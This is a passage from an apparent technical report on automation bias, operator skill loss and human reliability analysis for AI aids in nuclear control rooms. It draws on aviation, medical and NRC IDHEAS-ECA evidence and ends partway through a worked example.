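Adding a second person did not help either. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students worked alone and 48 pairs worked as pilot and co-pilot, with both responsible for monitoring. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to report and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either figure. The test was hard on the pairs because the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through and none of the students had trained as a crew. A parallel NASA study of professional two-person crews also found automation bias, but it did not compare them with pilots flying alone.

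This seems to conflict with the Korean simulator recordings, in which crews corrected more than half of their errors in gathering and reporting information. But a colleague who catches a misread gauge has looked at the gauge independently. If both people get their information about the plant from the same AI aid, they both receive its errors, so the second person is no longer an independent check.

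People who felt personally responsible tended to perform better. According to Stein, people who had internalised their accountability made fewer errors of both kinds, but merely complying with procedures was not linked to fewer errors. Skitka's students who believed that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors. These are correlations, so they do not prove that a company could reduce errors by telling its operators that they are accountable.

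Skitka also tested whether people overlook the contradicting evidence or see it and discount it. She asked 70 students to imagine an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. The students knew how reliable each source was, and they generally chose the more reliable one, with no overall preference for the computer. She concluded that people who follow wrong instructions usually haven't looked at anything else. If she is right, designers should focus on making sure operators see the contradicting reading. But the students were making calm choices on paper, and later results from medicine fit her explanation less well.

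### Experienced people and newer systems

More recent simulator work suggests that experience helps somewhat. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025), pilots flew with false satellite positions like those an attacker can create by transmitting fake signals. GPS is not AI, but the test is similar because the output looks normal and is wrong. Novices often kept trusting the GPS when other information visibly contradicted it. Experienced pilots were more cautious and more likely to radio for help when unsure, but they were less successful at working out what was happening. All the participants initially seemed to blame a failed instrument, and the most common bias was to look for information that supported their first explanation.

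*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested a diversion aid, which helps pilots choose another airport when a flight cannot continue as planned. The participants were 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, with a median of 2,500 flying hours. The aid used a hand-tuned scoring formula instead of machine learning, but it weighed so many criteria that its rankings were hard to follow. Half the pilots received its recommendations, and the others had versions that only displayed information.

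In the scenario meant to expose over-reliance, a power cut closed Hamburg airport an hour before landing. The aid recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, without considering that other flights bound for Hamburg might divert there too. In the real event behind the scenario, those flights had filled Hanover airport. All 16 pilots who received recommendations also came up with their own options. They thought more independently than the false engine fire would suggest.

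When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, however, ten of the 16 considered only the first airport on the list at some point in their decision. But so did six of the eight pilots who used one of the two versions without recommendations, in which the list put the nearest airport first. Urgency may therefore explain this better than trust in the aid. The researchers had also told the pilots that the aid considered only the criteria in its table, so they knew where to look for factors it had missed. Users of a learned model would often lack this advantage.

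There is little evidence from air traffic control. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) states that no existing system automates controllers' decisions, so there is no operating record to study. Trials have begun, and Unmanned Airspace describes one in which eight controllers, each with more than ten years' experience, separated simulated traffic with and without AI advice over three days. Eight people are too few to estimate how often controllers would accept bad advice if it came only rarely.

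Experiments outside these jobs mostly find that relevant training helps a little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. But cadets are trainees, and the experiment did not test whether they would miss something the AI failed to report.

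Laboratory research may exaggerate how readily professionals trust a wrong machine output. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. People paid by the task have good reason to accept the AI's suggestions quickly. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own work.

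That objection does not apply to the pilots with the false engine fire, who were doing their own job, or to the US Patriot missile crews in Iraq in 2003. In two incidents, those crews fired on friendly aircraft that the system had classified as threats, killing three people. Stein cites an analysis that named unwarranted trust in the system's classification as a primary contributing factor and blamed training that put too little emphasis on independent checks. The survey more plausibly shows that expertise and a personal stake reduce automation bias, by an amount that depends on the task.

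### What wrong advice does to accuracy

Few experiments compare operators' accuracy when a machine gives them correct advice, wrong advice and no advice. The closest figures come from medicine. Like operators, doctors train for a long time and can harm people if they make mistakes, but they usually have more time than a pilot and have nothing like a reactor control panel for monitoring a patient.

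In a large randomised study that Stein describes, clinicians diagnosed written cases with and without an AI model. An accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. A systematically biased model lowered it to 11.3 points below their unaided level. In another experiment, trainee doctors read heart traces correctly 57% of the time, but only 48% with a system that the researchers had manipulated to be wrong.

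Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports a larger loss. Dane Morey and colleagues asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to rate from 0 to 10 how worried they were about a series of patients. More accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%. When the AI was most wrong, their performance fell by more than 100%. A drop that large is possible because the researchers scored ratings of concern instead of counting right answers. With only 12 licensed nurses, the study provides little evidence about fully trained professionals.

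Every case in that experiment included the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The participants followed the wrong prediction even though this contradicting evidence was on the same screen. They may not have looked at it closely, as Skitka's explanation would suggest. But a designer cannot assume that displaying the right data next to the AI's advice will be enough to keep people from following wrong advice.

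### Why reactor operators are a special case

A reactor operator trusts a gauge partly for its track record, but also because the operator knows how it works and can check it against another channel. A learned model offers neither of these safeguards. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) argues that no amount of theoretical training will let pilots follow such a system's reasoning unless its designers add a layer of explanation. Without that layer, pilots can only come to trust the system or reject its advice. The same should hold for reactor operators, who would have to judge the model by its record.

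That record would come almost entirely from normal operation, because emergencies are rare. An operator who saw an AI aid give correct answers for five years might reasonably come to rely on it, but would have learned very little about how it performs after a pipe break. With a gauge that had been reliable for as long, the operator would at least know whether it could withstand the heat and steam that follow a break.

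Cross-checking also becomes harder. An AI aid that takes its data from the same sensors as the panel adds no new measurement, so its agreement with the panel is not evidence that the panel is right. But a crew that sees a gauge and a written diagnosis agree may well think it has two independent sources.

Despite this, some designs rely heavily on the crew. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a language-model assistant for digital control rooms and reports tests of it on a reactor simulator. One program diagnoses the initial fault from plant data, and others match the written procedure to the controls on the screen. Further programs estimate the operator's mental workload and the chance of operator error. If the calculated risk passes a threshold, the assistant must get human approval before acting.

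The approval step is meant to preserve the operator's authority, and it is safer than letting the assistant carry on. But the operator has to approve a suggestion based on a diagnosis someone else made, which invites errors of commission. The step also takes effect when the calculated risk is high, and that calculation includes the operator's own likelihood of error. The design may therefore rely most on the operator's judgement when the estimated likelihood of operator error is highest. A safety case for such a system would need tests in which the diagnosis is wrong and the crew has to notice.

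### Explanations and displayed uncertainty

The most popular remedy, having the AI explain itself, has produced poor results. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* summarises an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. Accuracy was no better than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the clinical study with the biased model, accuracy was 11.3 points below the unaided level without explanations and 9.1 points below it with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Morey and colleagues highlighted the relevant patient data for some participants, but the highlighting had very little effect beside the AI's prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar.

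Fluent text may be especially risky. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking whether they are accurate or consistent. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when participants saw only the AI's answer, professional tutors accepted its wrong assessments 66% of the time, compared with 76% for members of the public. When the AI also gave written reasoning, the difference between the groups was no longer significant. Tutoring differs greatly from reactor control, but the language-model aids being developed for operators also present their conclusions in fluent prose.

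Skraaning and Jamieson, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, distinguish two kinds of display transparency. "Seeing-into" transparency shows how the automation works inside, while "seeing-through" transparency shows its purpose and what it is doing. Bye thinks the inner workings of a learned model will remain a black box, but that the model might still be able to give the reasons behind a conclusion. In a control room, those reasons would be useful if the crew could test them. If an aid reports that feedwater is recovering because the discharge pressure of a particular pump is rising, an operator can check that pump's gauge. A general statement about the likelihood of recovery can't be checked this way. The medical results suggest that operators may not read even checkable reasons if the recommendation is much more prominent.

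Showing the AI's confidence has worked better. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several additions to an AI adviser. People who saw its confidence levels followed its advice more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Visual explanations helped only slightly, and participants who had to answer reflective questions still tended to follow wrong advice. But the benefit of showing confidence depends on the figure being accurate. A model can report high confidence in a situation unlike anything in its training data, and a crew that had learned to rely on the figure would then be worse off for seeing it.

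### Practising with a machine that fails

Training can help, but its content matters. In Skitka's experiment with crews, students who learned about automation bias and the errors it causes followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, against 3.84 for students with ordinary training, a reduction of about a third. Students who were told only that they must verify every instruction did not improve significantly, and neither did students who saw the word "Verify" on the screen with each instruction. None of the training reduced errors of omission. The EU AI Act's expectation that overseers stay aware of automation bias therefore has some experimental support, but only as a protection against following wrong instructions.

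Practice with automation failures appears to work better than warnings about them. Stein reports that aviation training reduces automation bias most when it exposes pilots to deliberate automation failures, although the bias does not disappear. If a plant adds AI failures to its simulator sessions, some should be silent, with the aid failing to report a fault that the panel shows, because errors of omission have proved the hardest to train away. The instructor would also need to include plenty of correct advice and score the crew on accepting it, or the training might teach operators to ignore the aid.

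Bye goes further with what he calls a "wild idea", a system that mixes good and bad advice at random to keep operators active. This is ordinary good practice in a simulator, but in a working control room it would mean deliberately giving a crew wrong advice, possibly during a real fault, and a regulator seems unlikely to accept that.

Another option is to make operators reach their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Some pilots in Zhang and colleagues' study did this unprompted, ignoring the recommendations until they had chosen an airport and then using them as a second opinion. A prior diagnosis gives the operator something to compare with the advice, but the operator may still abandon it. In several medical studies that Stein reviews, clinicians changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 6% to 11% of cases after seeing automated advice.

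An independent diagnosis also takes time, which a crew with dry steam generators may not have. A plant could reduce the delay by having one operator use the AI aid while another diagnoses the fault from the instruments without seeing the aid's output. Their judgments would then be independent, unlike those of Skitka's pairs, who watched the same aid. This would require a second qualified person in the room, but some companies hope AI will let them employ fewer operators.

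## Do operators lose awareness and skill when automation or AI does the work?

Having one operator diagnose a fault without the AI works only if that operator still has the awareness and skill to do it. Working beside a capable machine may erode both. During a shift, operators can lose situation awareness, which means knowing what state the plant is in, why, and where it is heading. They can usually rebuild it by studying the instruments for a while. Over months and years they can also lose skill, which they will not regain during an emergency.

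### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which researchers still debate, described the loss of both awareness and skill. It starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks that the designer can't automate, and must also monitor the machine and take over when it can't cope, regardless of whether people are good at these tasks.

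Operators need manual control skills to take over from automation. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and it settles quickly, whereas beginners overshoot and make it swing around the target. These skills fade without use, so someone who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. Such an operator also can't easily tell whether a strange response comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy control. Because people usually take over when something has already gone wrong, they need more skill than normal operation requires.

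Diagnosis also suffers without practice. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they build it by trying things and seeing the results, which classroom teaching can't replace. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

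Monitoring is also hard. Attention drifts from a quiet screen, and operators can't check a computer's decisions as it makes them, because companies install computers to weigh more factors, faster, than a person can. Operators can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". It is even harder with a learned model, because the model's workings are hidden.

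Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because operators rarely have to intervene when the automation is reliable.

Bainbridge offered an argument supported by a few older studies, and it applies to some tasks more than others. Reactor operators learned feed-and-bleed on simulators rather than on the job, so an AI aid in the control room takes none of that practice away. It could reduce everyday practice, such as interpreting alarms, tracing small faults and testing equipment. *Automating execution of surveillance procedures for NPP main control rooms* (2024) deals with the periodic tests that show whether a reactor's safety equipment is available. These tests take up much of the operators' time and attention, which is a good reason to automate them. The paper lists skill decay among the drawbacks of automation but doesn't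 measure it.

### Awareness during a shift

Researchers have tested part of this argument by varying how much automation people had and then making it fail. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 such experiments. Automation can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry it out. The researchers counted a system as more automated if it performed later steps in that sequence or more of any step. They then calculated the correlation between the degree of automation and each outcome.

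| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| **Performance while the automation works** | 16 | +0.51 |
| **Manual performance after it breaks down** | 9 | −0.34 |
| **Workload** | 12 | −0.24 |
| **Situation awareness** | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped when the automation worked and hurt when it stopped. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The correlations measure how consistently the results went in one direction, not how large the losses were, so a plant can't use them to estimate how many more errors its crew would make.

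The damage seemed greatest when the automation went from analysing the situation to choosing a response. For experiments that included this change, the correlation with manual performance after a breakdown was −0.90, although that figure appears to rest on only two experiments. One explanation is that people who have to choose an action must keep up with the situation. If so, an AI aid that suggests a diagnosis should harm awareness less than one that recommends a response. In practice, a language model can easily go from one to the other, because it can give both in the same sentence.

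Most of these experiments used students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the predictions with licensed crews in a full-scale reactor simulator, using data from a 2002 experiment at the Halden research project in Norway. Eight crews used a computerised procedure system at four settings, one of them manual. Each scenario began with a routine test of the pressure relief system, during which a relief valve stuck open. A disturbance and then a reactor trip required the same system again, and the crew had to close another valve quickly to stop the plant losing coolant.

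The crews' awareness scores rose with more automation, the opposite of what the meta-analysis predicts. Their workload and their handling of the stuck valve did not change measurably.

Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test, because a valve failed while the procedure system never gave wrong advice. A working aid may well help a crew manage a fault in the plant. They also object to the awareness questionnaire, which asked operators to rate how important various measurements were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. In their own ratings, the operators reported more trouble staying in the loop as automation increased, which supports the lumberjack effect. Eight crews may also be too few to reveal a real difference.

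Some of these objections are stronger than others. The crews did have to take over from the procedure system, because the stuck valve kept it from moving to its next step. The two researchers also later added data from two more scenarios, which gave them a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for. They still found no effect on response time or performance. The criticism of the questionnaire is harder to answer, particularly because operators filled it in after each scenario, when they might already have worked out what had happened. The finding that performance held up is therefore more convincing than the finding that awareness improved.

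Other reactor studies also did not find the expected harm. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed a 2009 experiment in which automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power. They searched the recordings for moments when operators had lost track of the plant and had experts examine 17 probable cases, but concluded that the expected losses of awareness were absent. In a French simulator study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and caused no measurable harm when something failed. But that study was small, and most participants were engineers working alone.

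Accident records give more support to the lumberjack effect. Of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents linked to automation, 58% involved crews who had fallen out of the loop or lost awareness. But these records leave out flights on which automation freed the crew to notice something they might otherwise have missed.

### Why the results differ

When automation stops, a licensed crew can draw on years of knowledge, written procedures, colleagues and a whole panel of instruments, while a student who has just learned a task on a screen has little to rely on. Jamieson and Skraaning go further and argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so researchers should be wary of predicting behaviour in one from experiments on the other. That reasoning also limits their own result, which came from one type of automation in one simulator.

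The kind of failure probably matters more. At Halden the automation stopped, and the crew could see that it had. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine, described in the previous section, had automation that kept running and gave false information. A crew could cope well with the first kind of failure and badly with the second.

Failures are also far more common in experiments than in real operation. People often miss the first failure of a reliable system and do better on later ones because by then they expect them. The Halden crews met a stuck relief valve in every scenario. They didn't always find the solution, but they had a reason to be alert that a crew in its fifth uneventful year with an AI aid would not have.

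Trained crews can keep track of the plant's state when automation carries out familiar steps and stops visibly. A safety case could reasonably use the Halden results to support a procedure system of that kind, but not an AI aid that might continue with a wrong diagnosis without signalling any uncertainty. Testing whether crews stay aware when using such an aid would require pausing the simulator partway through an event, blanking the screens and asking the operators what the pressure is and which valves are open. Most sessions would have to contain no AI failure, or the crews would learn to expect one.

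### Skill over months and years

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, by Casner, Geven and colleagues, is the best-known study of skill loss in automated cockpits. The researchers tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, according to a results table from the Flight Safety Foundation. The pilots flew with the automation on, then by hand, and finally by hand using only basic instrument readings. The researchers counted how often they strayed significantly from the correct speed, altitude or course.

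The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that the automation normally did for them. One weak point was keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display (Werfelman, 2015, *Use It or Lose It*). Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build and keep updating a picture of where they are, which he called "flat-out intellectual work". The pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also tended to do worse on these tasks.

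The study compares one skill with another and doesn't measure a decline, because it has no record of how well the 16 pilots flew before they spent years with automation. Its results do fit research from the 1970s, in which pilots who had stopped flying kept their physical skills fairly well but lost their skill at procedures and calculations within months. However, *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) found that precision in hand-flying also depended heavily on recent practice when 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach in a simulator.

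An autopilot mainly replaces steering, a skill people seem to retain fairly well. An AI aid that filters alarms or proposes a diagnosis instead replaces interpretation, which people seem to lose sooner. The meta-analysis suggests that such aids harm awareness relatively little during a shift, but they may harm skill more over the years.

Direct evidence about AI comes mostly from medicine. In a 2025 paper, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared only examinations done without the AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

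That is a large drop for such a short time, and lost skill may not explain all of it. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. The clinics also did far more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 in total, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. The strongest evidence is that examinations with the AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than the doctors had achieved without it before, so something else had probably changed, perhaps the mix of patients. The doctors may also have kept their skill but got used to waiting for a prompt. A plant would have to treat that habit differently from lost skill, because more practice at recognising faults does little for operators who no longer look for them.

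*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, January 2026) reports a randomised experiment on learning a new skill, in which 52 programmers completed tasks with a software library they had not used before. Those who had an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without one. Participants who asked the AI to explain things did better than those who simply had it write the code. An hour or so of programming is very different from two years of operator training, but the result is a reason not to give trainees the AI aid from their first day.

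### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. Valid airspeed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

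In their final report of 2012, French investigators attributed the accident partly to the crew's handling. The crew's control inputs destabilised the aircraft, and they did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The investigators also found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand or use that procedure at high altitude. The cockpit design added to the crew's difficulties because it had no clear display of the conflicting speeds. The stall warning also stopped when the measured speed fell below the range the computers treated as valid, although the aircraft was still stalled.

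The findings on training suggest that the co-pilots had never learned this particular task, although people often cite the crash as proof that automation made pilots forget how to fly. The autopilot flew almost all of every cruise, so they hadn't gained the experience at work, and their training hadn't provided it either. The autopilot gave a warning when it disconnected, but the crew still couldn't work out what the aircraft was doing.

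US regulators responded to the gap in training with a 2013 rule that required airlines to start training pilots in full stalls and in hand-flying without reliable airspeed by 2019.

### Keeping the skill alive

Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Pilots can do this in good weather, and the FAA has encouraged airlines to allow it since 2013. The finding that precision depends on recent practice supports this. A reactor's owner is unlikely to switch off working automation for practice, but an advisory AI is easier to do without. Operators could interpret the alarms from minor faults themselves while the AI ran with its output hidden, then compare their answers with that output. The plant's conventional controls would stay on throughout.

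Bainbridge says companies must provide simulator practice if operators cannot get hands-on time. A simple simulator is enough to teach how the process behaves, but training fast reactions requires a realistic one. Still pictures of a panel can teach operators to recognise some faults, but not those that appear as a change over time. Unforeseen faults cannot be simulated, so she argues that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

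How often operators need to practise is less clear. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, reports that system developers have struggled for decades to maintain skills cost-effectively, especially for military tasks that soldiers may never perform for real. If diagnostic skills fade within months, operators who rehearse a fault every two years practise it too rarely. Aviation's 90-day rule on take-offs and landings mostly exercises physical skills, which fade most slowly. Methods for estimating human error can account for the time since an operator last trained, but a plant still needs its own test results to choose a training interval.

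Some evidence from nuclear plants suggests that training protects awareness too. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) built a model from 212 event reports at Chinese reactors and identified stress and the quality of training as the main drivers of lost awareness. This evidence is limited because event reports reflect what investigators chose to write down, and the researchers checked part of the model against operators' ratings of their own awareness.

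This evidence indirectly supports holding simulator sessions without the AI. A plant could use them to check whether its crews are getting worse at diagnosing faults, provided it measured that skill before introducing the AI. The Polish clinics could detect a drop only because they had results from before they introduced AI.

Bye asks whether a generation that has only ever monitored and reviewed will still be able to intervene. Reactor operators' training offers some reassurance, because it already prepares them for emergencies that almost none of them will ever see. The Korean crews recorded on simulators made errors in fewer than 1% of their tasks. But those crews also ran real plants between training sessions and interpreted the alarms themselves. US reactor crews typically spend about one week in every five or six in training, and if AI took over everyday diagnosis, those weeks would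 have to provide nearly all of their practice at it. Early trials won't show whether that is enough, because the first crews to use AI aids will mostly be people who learned the job without them. Their results are likely to look better than those of the operators who replace them.

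## How does a safety case put a number on operator reliability?

When a plant's crews lose skill, the plant becomes less safe, but its risk assessment stays the same until somebody revises *p*ₕ, the chance that the crew fails to start feed-and-bleed in time. Engineers can use thousands of recorded starts to work out how often a pump fails, but they have no such record for feed-and-bleed because crews almost never need it. Analysts therefore break the action into smaller tasks, find error rates for similar tasks elsewhere, and adjust those rates for the conditions the crew would face.

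A safety case expresses operator reliability as a human error probability, the estimated chance that a required action fails when it is needed. Conditions that raise or lower the estimate, such as fatigue, noise or training, are called performance-influencing factors, and the multiplier for each is its weight. Much of the argument about tired or poorly trained operators is about how large these weights should be.

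### Three older methods

The best-known early method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the NRC. An analyst splits a procedure into steps and looks up the probability of error for each one in a table. Misreading an analogue meter, for instance, has a probability of 0.003. The analyst then adjusts for stress and for errors that make later errors more likely. THERP works best for reading instruments and operating switches. For diagnosis, it relies mainly on a curve that relates the chance of failure to the time available.

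Jeremy Williams developed a quicker method in Britain in the mid-1980s, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART). The analyst chooses one of a few generic task types and multiplies its error rate by a factor for each condition that applies. Unfamiliarity with the situation can multiply the rate by up to 17, and ill health by up to 1.2. The analyst also judges how strongly each condition applies and scales its factor to match, so unfamiliarity at half strength multiplies the rate by 9.

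The NRC published SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk HRA) in 2005. It divides tasks into only two kinds, diagnosis, with a starting error probability of 0.01, and action, with 0.001. Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023) explain in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* that SPAR-H's developers calibrated these starting values against THERP and another older method. Analysts then multiply the starting value by up to eight factors, including available time, training and fitness for duty (being rested, healthy and sober enough to work). When several conditions are bad at once, the multiplication can produce an impossible probability above 1.

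The NRC is exploring a move from SPAR-H to a newer method of evaluating human reliability, IDHEAS-ECA, for assessing events and faults at plants. It has found these evaluations difficult and slow, partly because its staff have limited access to plant-specific data.

### From an action to a probability

NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in October 2022, describes the newer method in eight steps. In the first few, which involve no arithmetic, the analyst writes an account of the accident, defines the action that could fail and its deadline, and identifies the critical tasks, which are those that must succeed for the action to succeed. For each critical task, the analyst decides which of five functions people must perform.

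| Function | How it could fail during feed-and-bleed | Lowest error probability allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Detection** | Nobody notices the low steam generator levels | 0.0001 |
| **Understanding** | The crew sees the levels but does not realise that normal cooling is lost | 0.001 |
| **Decision** | The crew understands the problem but keeps waiting for feedwater | 0.001 |
| **Execution** | An operator leaves a valve closed | 0.0001 |
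| **Coordination between teams** | The control room and staff elsewhere in the plant misunderstand each other | 0.001 |

The coordination row covers only coordination between separate teams. If two operators in the same control room misunderstand each other, the analyst counts the error under one of the other functions. Each probability assumes that the earlier functions succeeded, so the decision probability applies to a crew that has already understood the situation.

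Three factors set the base probability for each function: how familiar the situation is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. The other 17 factors have weights, which enter this formula:

*p* = *b* × [1 + (*w*₁ − 1) + (*w*₂ − 1) + …] ÷ *R*

Here *p* is the probability that one function fails, *b* is its base probability, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the weights. Every weight is at least 1, and a weight of 1 has no effect, so good conditions can remove a penalty but cannot lower the result below the base value.

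*R* accounts for the crew noticing and correcting its own error. The default of 1 gives no credit for this. The NRC provides no higher standard values because it has not studied recovery thoroughly enough. In the Korean simulator recordings, crews corrected 15 of 27 errors in gathering and reporting information, which would correspond to an *R* of a little over 2. But most of the data behind the base values already come from people who checked their own work or had a colleague check it, so an analyst who adds credit for ordinary checking may count it twice.

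To combine the functions, the analyst multiplies their chances of success and subtracts the result from 1. Call this combined figure *c*. A separate term, *t*, is the chance that the crew does everything correctly but too late. The human error probability is then:

*p*ₕ = 1 − (1 − *c*) × (1 − *t*)

### The NRC's figure for feed-and-bleed

The NRC demonstrates the method on feed-and-bleed, for a crew in a properly equipped control room that has lost both its main and auxiliary feedwater. It assigns detection a failure probability of 0.003 because the operators have to follow several signals at once. Understanding gets the minimum of 0.001 because their training and procedures make the diagnosis straightforward. The decision gets 0.0012, which includes a small addition for emotional stress.

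Execution starts at 0.001 because the procedure has many steps. The procedure includes a note to complete some of them quickly, so the analysts apply a weight of 3 for time pressure, which gives 0.003. Together, the four functions come to 0.0082, or about 1 failure in 120 attempts. That is close to the invented 1 in 100 used in the earlier calculation of how often a core overheats.

However, the figure assumes that the crew does not hesitate. The method's standard worksheet lists hesitation over feed-and-bleed as an example of an uncertainty to record. According to the worksheet, analysts who expect hesitation should use a different base value for the decision, 0.14, which is meant for people with conflicting goals. With that value and the same allowance for stress, the overall probability rises from 0.0082 to about 0.17.

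For the same crew and plant, an analyst who accounted for the reluctance described in the NRC's Davis-Besse manual would get a result about 20 times higher than one who did not.

### Running out of time

To estimate *t*, analysts compare the time the crew has with the time it needs. In the feed-and-bleed example, the crew has 18 to 22 minutes to act after the signal and needs 8 to 11. Both ranges leave out the extremes, so the analysts fit a curve to each and calculate how often the crew would need more time than it has. The result is about 5 in 100,000, which makes almost no difference to the total.

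That reassuring result depends on the margin. If every crew took 50% longer, the same curves would give a probability of nearly 4 in 100, several times the combined chance of all the other errors. As a plant's crews become slower, its calculated risk could therefore change little at first and then rise steeply.

The estimate also depends on which probability curve the analyst chooses. In a separate NRC example, a crew typically needs 20 minutes and has 30. The chance of running out of time ranges from 0.0029 to 0.025, depending only on which standard curve the analyst uses for the time available. With a single fixed deadline it falls to 0.00013, but the NRC warns that this shortcut underestimates the risk. A few crews usually take much longer than the rest, so the average response time is a poor guide to the slow crews most likely to run out of time.

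### What fatigue, noise and poor training weigh

The table gives the weights for conditions that operators might bring to work or meet there.

| Condition | Detection | Understanding | Decision | Execution | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sleep deprivation** | 2 | 1.21 | 1.11 | 2 | 1.2 |
| **Moderate distraction** | 2 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Loud or sudden noise** | 1.7 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
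| **Humid air, or heat above 33°C** | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| **Cold below 5°C** | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| **Extreme cold** | 2 | 2 | 1.15 | 2 to 20 | 2 |
| **Ill health or other physical stress** | 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.1 |
| **Last trained 6 to 12 months ago** | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| **Last trained over 4 years ago** | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Some of these numbers are placeholders. The NRC uses 1.1 where research indicates that a condition does harm but gives no figures, and 1.2 where its staff could not convert the available measurements into error rates. It acknowledges that the true effects could be larger or smaller. The weight of 1.1 for a sick operator's understanding and decisions therefore does not represent a measured 10% increase in errors.

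The NRC's tables also group ill health in one row with air pollution, long exposure to noise and disrupted sleep cycles, so an operator with a fever gets the same weight as one who has just changed shifts. A plant with no effective control over fitness for duty gets a weight of 1.1 for every function, which is also a placeholder.

Other weights come from expert judgement. The largest weight in the method is 50, for the effect of badly prioritised or scheduled work on understanding and decisions. Three experts estimated it in 2021, and the NRC requires analysts to document the uncertainty when they use it.

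The method draws on a database that the NRC compiled from an extensive literature review, including records from real operations and simulators. NRC staff gave most credence to data collected systematically from nuclear plants and least to laboratory experiments with students. They derived the weights from the data available in July 2019 and filled gaps by interpolation and judgement. The NRC published a report on the database, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025), in January, and a handbook that includes a verification of the data, *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* (2025), in July. Verifying the data is a useful check on the method's inputs, but it does not test whether the method predicts what crews do.

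### A tired crew and an untrained one

Suppose a control-room crew must take an action it has trained for but seldom performs. The base probabilities of error are 0.001 for detection, 0.01 for understanding, 0.01 for decision and 0.001 for execution. Only one team is involved and it has plenty of time, so the coordination and time terms drop out.

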